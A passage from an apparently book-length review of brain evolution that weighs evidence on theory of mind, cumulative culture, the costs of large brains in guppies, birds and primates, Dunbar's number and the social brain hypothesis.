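The accounts also differ on the main use of theory of mind. It helps people anticipate and exploit others on the Machiavellian view, whereas on the cultural view it helps a learner work out what a teacher knows and which of the teacher's actions matter. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested predictions from both views on 280 children in Vancouver, nearly all aged three to six.

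In the game, one player divides four stickers between two baskets. The other player picks a basket, and the first player keeps what is left. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then took the first player's place for four rounds against the same opponent. Some children saw an even split. Others saw a three-to-one split, and the opponent either generously took the single sticker or selfishly took the three. For a control group, a box hid the baskets.

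| What the child saw | Split that wins the most stickers | Split that copies the adult | Children who split evenly in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baskets hidden | Even is the safe choice | None to copy | 62% |
| Even split | Even is the safe choice | Even | 91% |
| Uneven split, generous opponent | Uneven | Uneven | 28% |
| Uneven split, selfish opponent | Even | Uneven | 28% |

The selfish opponent is the clearest test, because copying the adult earns one sticker a round instead of the two from an even split. Most children copied anyway, and four rounds of experience changed their choices only a little. They were just as likely to split unevenly with a selfish opponent as with a generous one.

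Before dividing the stickers, the adult also performed actions that served no purpose, such as counting, tapping and shuffling them. Children with a better theory of mind copied fewer of these actions, while children with higher general ability copied more. Neither ability was reliably associated with choosing the split that won the most stickers. Baimel and colleagues conclude that theory of mind makes children more selective learners.

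The experiment shows that young children in one Canadian city use theory of mind more readily for learning than for strategy, but it is much weaker evidence about what selected for this ability in their ancestors. A child who sees adults play an unfamiliar game has good reason to assume that they know how to play, and may learn to exploit opponents later. The adult the children had watched also stayed in the room, which is known to encourage copying. Baimel and colleagues themselves expect people to learn the rules of their society before they manipulate those rules.

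### A wheel that got faster

A group can also make progress without its members becoming more capable. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the centre and whether they were balanced.

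The students worked one after another in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed of the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, not far from the maximum of about 154. Scores on the test of understanding did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of ten at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end.

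In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They tended to try only designs that followed from the theory.

Derex's team saw this as support for the view that people can develop complicated technology, such as bows and kayaks, by keeping small improvements they don't fully understand. If so, a sophisticated tool is poor evidence that its makers were good at reasoning about how it worked.

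Two later versions of the experiment cast doubt on the claim that understanding stood still. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports an experiment with longer tests, in which understanding improved along with the wheel. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 18 chains with 90 participants. The participants' written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the original type of test were unrelated to either the accuracy of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that this test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

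In all three experiments, later generations produced faster wheels, so the improvement is well supported, but the claim that people learned nothing about the cause is not. The participants were also educated adults who avoided many useless designs from the start. The experiments therefore show that a chain of people can achieve more than its members understand, but not that it could do so if its members reasoned poorly.

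### What one brain gains from shared knowledge

A group's collective intelligence, its ability to solve problems together, can increase without its members becoming more intelligent. The fifth student in a chain built a faster wheel than the first mainly because the fifth had better information. But selection acts on differences in how many offspring individuals have, so a technique that helps everyone equally does not favour larger brains.

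A growing stock of knowledge can still raise the return to an individual brain. Suppose people have room for 20 techniques and choose the most useful ones, and the value of techniques is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone with room for one more can add the 21st best, which will be worth about 0.19 in a group that knows 25 techniques and about 0.96, five times as much, in a group that knows 500. But in a group that knows 5,000, it will be worth just under 1, so more knowledge of the same quality soon stops raising the return much.

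The return to intelligence keeps rising only if later techniques are more valuable than any earlier ones and people with larger brains get more out of them than others do. Cumulative culture may satisfy the first condition for a long time. The second is less certain because, as Humphrey suggested, technology can also replace individual intelligence. For example, a better tool may let a mediocre hunter do nearly as well as a brilliant one.

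Specialisation can lower the return to a large brain further. If one member makes nets and another knows the medicinal plants, each can trade for the other's nets or remedies without learning how to make them. The group then needs a large total memory, but no single brain has to hold much of it. A specialist may still need great skill in one field, so the effect on selection depends on how much talent improves performance in each job and whether success at it leads to more children.

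Individual reasoning regains some of its value when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the preparation of manioc, a root that can be poisonous if prepared badly. Cooks can follow the traditional steps safely without knowing why they work. But if the usual materials run out, someone who understands the purpose of each step is better able to find a substitute, which the neighbours can then copy.

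## What a larger brain costs, and whether cooperation lifts the limit

The models of rivalry, cooperation and culture all assumed a penalty for extra brain tissue, and the size of that penalty strongly influenced where brain growth stopped. To find the real penalty, researchers compare species with different brain sizes, or breed animals for larger brains and see what else changes.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

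In 2013 a team led by the biologist Alexander Kotrschal published the results of breeding guppies, small fish from Trinidad, for brain size. The team began with three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living guppy, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and a small-brained line from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest.

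After two generations of selection, the two kinds of line differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues found in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (2019) that the number of neurons also differed, by 11.9 per cent.

To test learning, the team showed females cards with two or four symbols and put food beside only one. When the cards later appeared without food, the large-brained females did better at choosing the right one. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

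Sue Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, suspected that the small-brained females had eaten less during training, or that the large-brained ones had preferred one of the numbers from the start. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) replies that every fish ate daily, since it was fed only during training, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference for either number.

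Later tests found that large-brained fish had an advantage in some kinds of learning but not others. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reported that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained females to find food under a red or a yellow disc and switched the rewarded colour ten times. Large-brained females learned faster after each switch and remembered the last rule better after a two-day break. An animal that had grasped that the rule kept changing would have got better at switching, but neither the large-brained nor the small-brained females did.

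De Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, tested whether brain size affects guppies' ability to recognize each other, which social life depends on. Each guppy could spend time near a fish it had lived with for over a year or near a stranger. The guppies preferred the familiar fish, regardless of brain size. This is evidence against the idea that just telling companions apart requires a large brain, though guppies have much less to remember about each other than monkeys do.

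In one experiment, a larger brain helped female guppies survive a predator but did not help males, perhaps because large-brained males are more colourful and easier to see. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and later added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50 per cent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44 per cent of the small-brained ones.

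Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) reported in *Large brains, short life* that, in safe tanks with plenty of food, the small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and the large-brained fish for 1,044. Few wild guppies in dangerous waters live long enough for faster ageing to matter. It would matter more in a species that had already escaped most of its predators, the condition Alexander thought had started the human runaway.

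The large-brained fish had other disadvantages. Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, transplanted single scales between fish and found that large-brained guppies reacted more weakly to a first graft, though not to a second. Large-brained females grew more slowly when young, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (2015), even though they ate and digested food as well as the others.

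These experiments show that selection for a larger brain can reduce growth, fertility and lifespan, at least in guppies. They don't measure the selection gradient, because nobody has worked out the net effect of a larger brain on the number of offspring guppies have in even one natural stream.

### Guts, fat and slow breeding

The smaller guts fitted the expensive tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler had proposed in 1995 to explain how human ancestors met the energy needs of their brains. They reasoned that because a resting human uses about as much energy as expected for a mammal of that size, even though the brain uses far more than expected, something else in the body must use less. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is unusually small. Since a small gut can process only food that is easy to digest, Aiello and Wheeler linked the growth of the brain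 to a richer diet with more meat.

Researchers have found that larger brains go with smaller guts in primates, birds and some fish. But in a 2011 study of 100 mammal species, Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler reported that the relationship disappeared once they left body fat out of the comparison. Larger-brained mammals had less fat instead. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after adjusting for body size. Their result casts doubt on the assumption that the gut had to shrink enough to supply all the extra energy for a larger brain, because human ancestors may have met part of that need by taking in more energy.

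In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was concerned about extending the guppy result to other animals and wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

Under Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis (2009), an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Across species, much of the saving seems to come from reproduction. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), larger brains tend to slow development and reduce the rate at which animals breed.

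Slow development is a disadvantage even for an animal that eventually has as many offspring as a faster-developing one. If each female leaves two surviving daughters, a population with ten-year generations grows by about 7 per cent a year, and one with 20-year generations by about 3.5 per cent. In a population that isn't growing, the delay itself matters much less, and the main danger is dying before maturity.

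*Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 comparison of primate species, found that the young of larger-brained species take longer to reach breeding age but are more likely to survive to it. Brain size had about twice as strong an effect on their survival as body size. Despite this better survival, the study found that larger-brained species have a much lower maximum rate of population growth. A large-brained species can therefore maintain its numbers in ordinary years but recovers slowly from a disaster.

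Isler and van Schaik gave the name "grey ceiling" to the brain size at which a species would breed too slowly to last. They thought the great apes were close to it, and that early humans got past it because mothers had help.

### Who feeds the growing brain

A young animal has to build its brain before the brain is much use for finding food. In *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds*, Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2021; final version 2023) argued that few animals could do this alone, and that large brains could evolve only where parents supplied the energy.

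The researchers tested the idea on 1,176 species of birds. Relative brain size was closely related to how developed the chicks were at hatching, how large the eggs were for the mother's size, and how long the parents fed their young. Chicks that hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food, like those of crows, grow into adults with larger brains than chicks that soon feed themselves, like those of hens. Once they knew how much the parents provided, information about the adults' social life and ecology improved their predictions of brain size only slightly.

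Such a correlation could arise because clever parents are better at feeding their young. But Szymon Drobniak, a member of the team, told the Jagiellonian University that brain size began to change only after parental care had changed. That order fits the view that care allowed large brains to evolve, but it is a reconstruction from living species.

*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (2025) reports part of the same pattern outside birds. Among ray-finned fishes, amphibians, and sharks and their relatives, but not among reptiles, species that guard or provision their eggs have larger newborns for their size. A larger newborn has already received more of the energy it needs to grow.

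Parental feeding is a form of cooperation that evolves easily, because each parent shares half its genes with its young. Help from others could further reduce the burden of a large brain. A lone hunter who succeeds on one day in five goes without meat on 80 per cent of days. If ten such hunters share everything and their luck is independent, they all go without on only 11 per cent. A brain needs energy every day, so a steadier supply makes a larger brain less dangerous even if total food stays the same. Helpers who feed a weaned child also allow its mother to have the next one sooner, which offsets the slower breeding that comes with a large brain.

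The evidence that helpers matter for brain size is weaker than the evidence that parents do. *Extended parental provisioning* reports that, in birds, brain size correlates with how long the young receive food but not with the number of carers. Two parents may be enough for a crow, but a human child needs food from others for well over a decade, and its mother usually has younger children before it can support itself. Helpers may therefore have made more difference to hominins than they do to birds.

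### Helpless infants and clever parents

Infant care could also increase the benefit of intelligence. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed that this could lead to runaway selection for larger brains. A baby with a large head has to be born early to fit through the birth canal, which makes it more helpless, so it needs more intelligent parents. More intelligent parents have larger brains, and so do their children, who have to be born even earlier.

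In their model, a baby whose head has radius g at birth survives the birth with probability

1/(1 + e^(g − V)),

where V is 5.48 centimetres, a typical radius for a human newborn. It then survives to maturity with probability

e^(−0.4M/I),

where M is the number of months from birth to maturity and I is the parents' intelligence. Doubling their intelligence halves the rate at which children die.

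The table shows the chance of surviving both stages, calculated from the formulas for parents whose intelligence, in the model's units, equals their head radius in centimetres. Piantadosi and Kidd also use this simplification.

| Adult head radius | Born 7 months after conception | Born 9 months after conception | Born 15 months after conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 30% | 36% | 54% |
| 8.4 cm (typical human) | 54% | 52% | 7% |
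| 16.8 cm | 71% | 12% | 0% |

Infants with small heads do best when born late and well developed. For infants with large heads, a late birth is nearly always fatal but an early one is fairly safe, and larger-brained parents are better at keeping an early-born child alive. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Those that started with fairly large brains and early births moved towards larger brains and earlier births, while the others moved towards smaller brains and later births. Piantadosi and Kidd acknowledge that something else must therefore have brought human ancestors to the point where this feedback could begin.

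The returns to intelligence fall during this runaway. Among babies born at seven months, doubling head radius from 4.2 to 8.4 centimetres raises survival by 24 percentage points, but doubling it again adds only 17. Brains keep growing anyway because the model includes no penalty for the energy they use and an earlier birth can always avoid the danger of a larger head, although in reality a baby born too early can't breathe.

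Two other assumptions look doubtful. In the model, a newborn with a head of typical human size has a 50 per cent chance of surviving birth, which is far too low. The model's growth formula also makes every child mature about 20 months after conception, whatever the size of its brain. Real primates with larger brains take longer to grow up, so the model leaves out one of the best-documented drawbacks of a large brain.

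It is also unclear whether human babies are born early. Pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks in humans, gorillas and orangutans, and 32 in chimpanzees, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025). The case for early birth rests largely on the size of the newborn's brain, which is 26 to 30 per cent of its adult size in humans and 40 per cent in chimpanzees. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) calculates that, by this measure, humans are born seven months too soon. But the percentage would also fall if the brain grew more after birth and the timing of birth stayed the same.

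Biologists also disagree about what limits a baby's size at birth. The traditional view is that walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, which leaves little room for the head. Another view is that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. Cooperation could ease an energy limit, since companions can bring a pregnant woman food, but it could not widen her pelvis.

Piantadosi and Kidd tested their account on 23 primate genera, or groups of closely related species. They measured infants' helplessness by age at weaning, and intelligence by combined results from many laboratory tests. Genera that wean later tended to do better on the tests, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The relationship held when they allowed for shared ancestry, and in most analyses it remained statistically significant when they also controlled for a measure of brain or body size.

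But late weaning does not necessarily mean that newborns are helpless. A large, slowly growing brain could delay weaning on its own, as the expensive brain hypothesis would predict, and the analysis did not control for diet, group size or lifespan. The link between helplessness and intelligence also fails for many mammals outside the primates. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (2023) reports that the most helpless newborns are usually blind and naked, and are born in large litters after short pregnancies. Mice fit this pattern, although their mothers are not unusually intelligent.

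The model offers an explanation for why such intelligence appeared in a mammal and not in the much older lineages of fish and reptiles. The young of an egg-laying animal can grow a large skull after the egg is laid, so a large brain does not force an early birth. Crows and parrots became intelligent without live birth, which is a problem for this explanation, but Piantadosi and Kidd reply that care of helpless young can favour intelligence without starting runaway selection.

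Helpers could strengthen or weaken this feedback. They let infants survive being born earlier, which allows larger heads to evolve, but they also make a child's survival depend less on its parents' intelligence.

### Wires, delays and heat

Even with unlimited food and safe births, a brain could not grow indefinitely and still work in the same way. If it doubled in length, width and height, its volume would rise eightfold, and it would hold eight times as many neurons of the same size. A signal crossing it would have to travel twice as far, so it would need to go twice as fast to arrive as quickly as before. In nerve fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so each long fibre would have to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, and would take up eight times as much space. If there were also eight times as many long fibres, they would need 64 times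 the space in a brain only eight times larger.

Real brains avoid this by giving up some speed and some connections. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter consists mostly of long fibres. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that, across mammals, ten times as much grey matter in the cortex goes with about 17 times as much white matter. White matter therefore takes up a growing share of the cortex, but there is much less of it than full connection at constant speed would require. James Ringo and colleagues suggested in 1994 that the two halves of a large brain specialise because signals take too long to pass between them. A larger brain can therefore hold more, but its parts work together less closely, and each added gram probably contributes less to tasks that need the whole brain at once.

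Heat is a weaker limit on brain size. Doubling a brain's length, width and height gives it eight times as much tissue producing heat and only four times as much surface to lose it from. However, blood carries most of the heat away, so a larger brain can stay cool if its blood supply grows with it.

None of this explains why the human brain stopped growing at its present size. A human brain weighs less than one and a half kilograms, while an elephant's weighs about five and a sperm whale's about eight, and neither animal overheats. Cooperation can divide a problem among several people, though it can't make nerve fibres conduct faster.

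### Too much of a good ability

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't already smarter. Small molecular changes can improve memory in laboratory animals, yet these changes don't seem to have become common in nature. Hills and Hertwig concluded that such improvements must also do harm, either to performance on the same task or to other abilities.

Attention illustrates the first kind. People get little from a task if they give up too soon, but they miss better opportunities if they persist too long. In one of their examples, the rewards of a task tail off with time and switching to another takes five seconds. The formula gives a best time to stay of about 2.9 seconds, and a person who stays for ten seconds gets over a third less reward per second. This may be why drugs that sharpen attention tend to help people who perform poorly without them, while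 people who already do well often gain nothing or get worse.

As an example of how strength in one mental ability can harm others, Hills and Hertwig cited Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they changed with every expression and he noticed every change. A memory that keeps everything may make it harder to pick out what stays the same. Hills and Hertwig also noted that people with a large working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore.

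They argued that evolution balances such abilities against each other. If both bring diminishing returns, improving one past the best balance is worth less than the accompanying loss in the other. Selection will then act against the change even if it uses no extra energy.

This is a good argument against assuming that more memory or more focus is always better. It is less convincing as an argument that intelligence as a whole is limited. An animal can be too persistent or not persistent enough, but one that judged more accurately when to stop would do better at every task of this kind. The trade-offs also apply to a brain of a given size. A larger brain might have room for both a detailed memory and the ability to generalise, though it would use more energy. If two abilities need opposite settings of the same circuit, extra room would not help, and companions would help only by allowing different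 people to specialise.

### How far help can go

When a grandmother feeds a child, the mother has to provide less food, but someone still has to gather it. Suppose an adult gathers 3,000 kilocalories a day and needs 2,400, of which the brain uses 400. That leaves 600 to give away. If everyone's brain doubles in size and adults gather no more than before, each adult needs 2,800 and can give away only 200, while the children need more because their brains are larger too. Cooperation can support ever larger brains only if each increase in brain size brings in enough extra food to meet the added needs of both adults and children.

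Cleverer foragers may well bring in more food for a time, and this could have let hominin brains grow much larger than an ape mother working alone could sustain. But a hunting party can't take more game than the land supports, and a better-fed population grows until there is less food for each member.

How steeply the cost rises with intelligence matters as much as its size. In the earlier toy example, with a cooperative boost of 0.1, halving a cost that rises linearly with intelligence removes the limit, whereas halving one that rises with the square of intelligence only moves the limit from 10 to about 16. Real costs probably resemble the steeper kind. White matter grows faster than the grey matter it connects, and birth suddenly becomes dangerous once the baby's head is too large for the birth canal. Help with food and infants has most likely raised the limit, perhaps by a lot, without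 removing it.

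## Do more social species have larger brains?

If social life rewards intelligence, and companions help to feed growing brains, species with more demanding social lives should have evolved larger brains. Biologists began looking for this pattern in primates in the early 1990s and later extended the search to whales, birds, rodents and insects. Most of these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence and group size for social demands.

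### Dunbar's number

Dunbar described each primate's brain by its neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. From 38 genera he obtained the equation

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log CR,

where N is the average group size, CR is the neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. The human ratio is about 4.1, and its logarithm is 0.613. Multiplying this by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and ten to that power is about 148. A chimpanzee, with a ratio of about 3.2, comes out at 64. No other living primate has a ratio close to the human one, so the human figure extends the line well past the data.

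Along this line, group size doubles when the ratio rises by only 23 per cent. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much a brain can store, but this is a further sign that primates don't store every relationship around them.

The figure of 150, known as Dunbar's number, became famous, and the Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to stay below it. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species and with methods that allow for shared ancestry. Several species of macaque, for example, may have similar brains and groups because they inherited both from one ancestor, so they don't count as independent tests. The table shows some of the resulting predictions for humans.

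| Brain measure | Primate species | Method | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, allowing for the rest of the brain | 71 | Bayesian | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Neocortex ratio | 71 | Bayesian | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Neocortex ratio | 71 | Least squares | 42 | 5 to 336 |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | Bayesian | 80 | 4 to 330 |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | Least squares | 24 | 3 to 176 |

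Lindenfors and his colleagues concluded that "specifying any one number is futile". They also pointed out that Dunbar's equation predicts an average, although people usually quote the result as an upper limit.

Dunbar replied in The Conversation's *Dunbar's number* that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Least squares treats the brain measurements as exact, and if they contain errors, the line comes out too flat. Reduced major axis regression, which he had used, allows for errors in both quantities. He wrote that, with the same data, least squares predicts a human group size of 71 and his method predicts 158. His objection matters if the aim is to find the true slope. But least squares is the standard choice for predicting one quantity from a measurement of another, and Dunbar's number is a prediction of that kind.

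In their reply, *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and the biologist Susanne Shultz argue that primates fall on four parallel lines, or grades, and that a single line through all of them is too shallow. The line for the apes' grade predicts a human group of 152, close to the average of 154 from 24 estimates of the size of real human communities and personal networks. Those estimates range from 72 to 250.

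The match is less impressive than it looks. Dunbar and Shultz found the grades by cluster analysis, and fitting each cluster separately improves the fit even when the clusters mean nothing. They did find similar grades with five sets of brain measurements, which is some evidence that the grades are real. But there are few apes to fit a line to, because gibbons live in pairs and orangutans mostly alone, which leaves gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos. Estimates of human networks also depend on what researchers count as a relationship. Russell Bernard and Peter Killworth used several methods to count acquaintances in the United States and found an average of about 290.

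Dunbar and Shultz also object to the wide intervals. Their own least-squares line through all the primates has a narrow interval of 55 to 120, which covers the uncertainty about the height of the line, and a wide one of 26 to 251, which covers the scatter of the points around it. They say that only the narrow interval matters, because they want to predict the human average and not each person's number of friends. But every point on their graph is the average for a species. The scatter therefore shows how far a species' average can lie from the line, so the wide interval is the right one for predicting the human average.

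### Fruit, leaves and companions

The human number could be wrong even if sociality drove the growth of primate brains, but two studies in 2017 questioned that link too. In one, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species, controlling for body size and shared ancestry. Diet predicted brain size, but none of their measures of sociality did. Fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight.

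In the other study, Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton used two large collections of brain measurements. Twenty years earlier, Barton had written with Dunbar about a "spiralling arms race" of social competitors. In both collections, brain size correlated with ecological variables such as diet and home range size, and hardly at all with group size. But the results differed between the collections, even when Powell and her colleagues restricted both to the same species and used the same predictors. They doubted that such correlations could reveal what had selected for large brains.

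*Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) compared published measurements for more than 1,000 bird species and found that their brain and body size estimates also varied substantially between datasets.

Dunbar and Shultz defend the social explanation on several grounds. They distinguish what a brain is for from what supplies its energy, as Dunbar had done before, and they treat fruit, which supplies more energy than leaves, as fuel for the brain. Living in a group also serves a purpose, usually safety from predators. They argue that predators made primates form larger groups, the groups selected for larger brains, and the brains required better food.

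For this reason, a correlation between brain size and eating fruit doesn't prove that finding fruit takes intelligence. The same caution applies to group size, because large brains may make large groups possible.

Dunbar and Shultz also object to how their critics set up the statistics. DeCasien's and Powell's teams both treated brain size as the outcome and tested whether group size and diet predicted it, whereas earlier studies had treated group size as the outcome. With several variables, this choice can change the result, and Dunbar and Shultz got four different patterns from Powell's data by changing which variable they treated as the outcome. They prefer path analysis, which compares whole networks of causes and effects. In both teams' data, it linked brain size, and the neocortex in particular, closely to group size, while the share of fruit in the diet was linked mainly to the older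 parts of the brain beneath the cortex.

Path analysis can rule out some causal networks, but several often fit the same data equally well. In the network that Dunbar and Shultz favour, brain size influences group size and diet. They take this to describe how brain size limits animals today, and infer that selection ran the other way in the past. That inference may be correct, but it comes from their theory and not from the data.

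There is also disagreement about whether to correct for shared ancestry. Dunbar and Shultz say that analyses of primates need no such correction, because closely related species do not resemble one another much in social behaviour. But if the apes lie on a line of their own, related species depart from the general trend by similar amounts, and the correction is meant to handle that kind of similarity.

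The order in which sociality and brain size changed would be better evidence than the strength of their correlation. Dunbar and Shultz cite a 2007 study by Pérez-Barbería and colleagues that reconstructed these changes along the family trees of three orders of mammals. In carnivores and hoofed mammals, a change in sociality usually came before a change in brain size. In primates the two always seemed to change together, and brain size never went back down. Feedback between brain size and sociality could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that affected both at about the same time, such as a move to a habitat with more predators.

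### Whales, carnivores, birds and octopuses

Group size is a poor predictor of brain size in most other animals. Dunbar and Shultz accept that the relationship they find in monkeys and apes holds in only a few other groups of mammals: dolphins, elephants, and the horse and camel families. But in a 2017 comparison of whales and dolphins, Kieran Fox, Michael Muthukrishna and Shultz found the largest brains in species that live in mid-sized groups, and smaller ones both in species with small, loose groups and in those that form very large pods.

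In many birds, bats and hoofed mammals, species that form pairs have larger brains. Birds that pair for life, such as crows and parrots, have larger brains than birds whose pairs last one season, and these have larger brains than birds that mate promiscuously and live in anonymous flocks. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, a 2017 defence of the social brain hypothesis by Dunbar and Shultz, concludes that the quality of relationships is what matters. An animal with a lasting partner has to anticipate that partner's behaviour and coordinate with it for years, as a primate does with an ally.

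If demanding relationships favor large brains, the hypothesis can explain large brains in both pairs and troops, and it fits the idea that living in a herd of strangers takes little thought. This explanation also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because large brains count as support whether a species lives in large groups or in pairs. To test it, researchers need to measure how demanding a relationship is before they look at the brains. The other explanation for birds is that two parents can feed helpless chicks for longer, and feeding by parents predicted birds' brain size much better than adult social life did.

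Carnivores offer little support for the hypothesis. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen et al., 2026) summarises a study that included fossils and found that dogs and their relatives alone accounted for the apparent link between sociality and larger brains. Dunbar and Shultz argue that hunting does not demand a large brain, because cats face hard decisions when they stalk prey but their brains have grown very little over their whole history. But lions, the most social cats, show that living and hunting in a group doesn't necessarily start a runaway increase in brain size either.

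The psychologist Harry Jerison noted that in the fossil record, the brains of hoofed mammals and of the carnivores that hunted them grew larger together, with the prey usually ahead. If he was right, conflict between species can also cause a rising demand for intelligence, even without companions.

Cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are the clearest evidence that large brains can evolve without much social life. Most species are short-lived, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, and many are cannibalistic. Basava and colleagues read 3,933 papers and assembled data on all 79 species with comparable brain measurements. They tested what the cultural brain model of Muthukrishna, who was also on the team, implies for animals that learn mainly by themselves.

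Gregarious cephalopods had somewhat smaller brains for their body size than solitary ones, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. It was nearly the same among squid and cuttlefish alone, so the solitary octopuses were not responsible for it. Species that live on or near the sea floor had larger brains for their body size than open-water species, and species that range into deep water had smaller ones. Basava and colleagues consider shallow water and the sea floor richer in food and more varied.

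The team had registered its predictions in advance, but the one about sociality was easy to meet because it allowed for a weak relationship, none or a negative one. "Gregarious" here mostly means that a squid swims in a school, and Dunbar and Shultz would not expect schooling to need a large brain. The results therefore don't show that close relationships have no effect, but they do show that an animal can gain enough from intelligence to outweigh the burden of a large brain, even with hardly any cooperation.

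The evidence across all animals is more favourable to the social hypothesis. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, by Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, combined comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development, and found that sociality and cognition tended to go together in all three. The effect was no stronger in primates than in other animals. But nearly all the studies were of mammals and birds, and very few were of insects, which include some of the most cooperative animals.

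### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparisons within a species avoid many of these difficulties, because the animals share a body plan, a diet and most of their history. For a study published in 2018, Benjamin Ashton, Amanda Ridley, Alex Thornton and Emily Edwards tested 56 wild Australian magpies, which live in territorial groups and often help raise one another's young. The birds came from groups of 3 to 12.

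Each bird did four tasks. It had to reach food in a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall, learn which colour marked a reward, learn the opposite rule when the colours switched, and remember where food was hidden. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Birds from larger groups did better overall.

In repeated tests of young birds, the difference between large and small groups appeared during their first year, which suggests that growing up among many companions improves performance. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025) reports a link between young magpies' cognitive development and their social interactions. If the effect comes from experience, there may be no genetic difference between birds in large and small groups for natural selection to act on.

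The study's most valuable result is that females that performed better also had greater reproductive success, on three separate measures. Very few studies of animal intelligence connect it to offspring, and a theory about fitness returns depends on that link. A later review, *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018), reports similar links between group size and performance in other animals, and in some cases higher reproductive success.

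The magpie evidence supports the weakest of the four claims about rising returns, that better performers leave more offspring. Even that claim is uncertain, because being healthy and well fed might make a female better at both solving puzzles and raising chicks.

Results are less uniform in other species. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, tested free-ranging Japanese macaques. Monkeys better connected in the grooming network did better at a task that required holding back an impulse, but not at the other tasks.

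### Close cooperation with small brains

Some of the most cooperative animals have smaller brains, or smaller centres for learning, than their solitary relatives. In 2015, Sean O'Donnell and colleagues compared 29 wasp species, from solitary hunters to species with large colonies. The mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle learning and memory, took up a smaller share of the brain in social wasps than in solitary ones.

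O'Donnell and his colleagues explain this by "distributed cognition". A solitary wasp has to find prey, build a nest, remember where it is and defend it by herself. A worker in a colony can do fewer jobs and rely on signals from her nestmates. The colony may handle more information while each wasp handles less. The same could happen wherever animals divide knowledge among themselves, as people do when they specialise.

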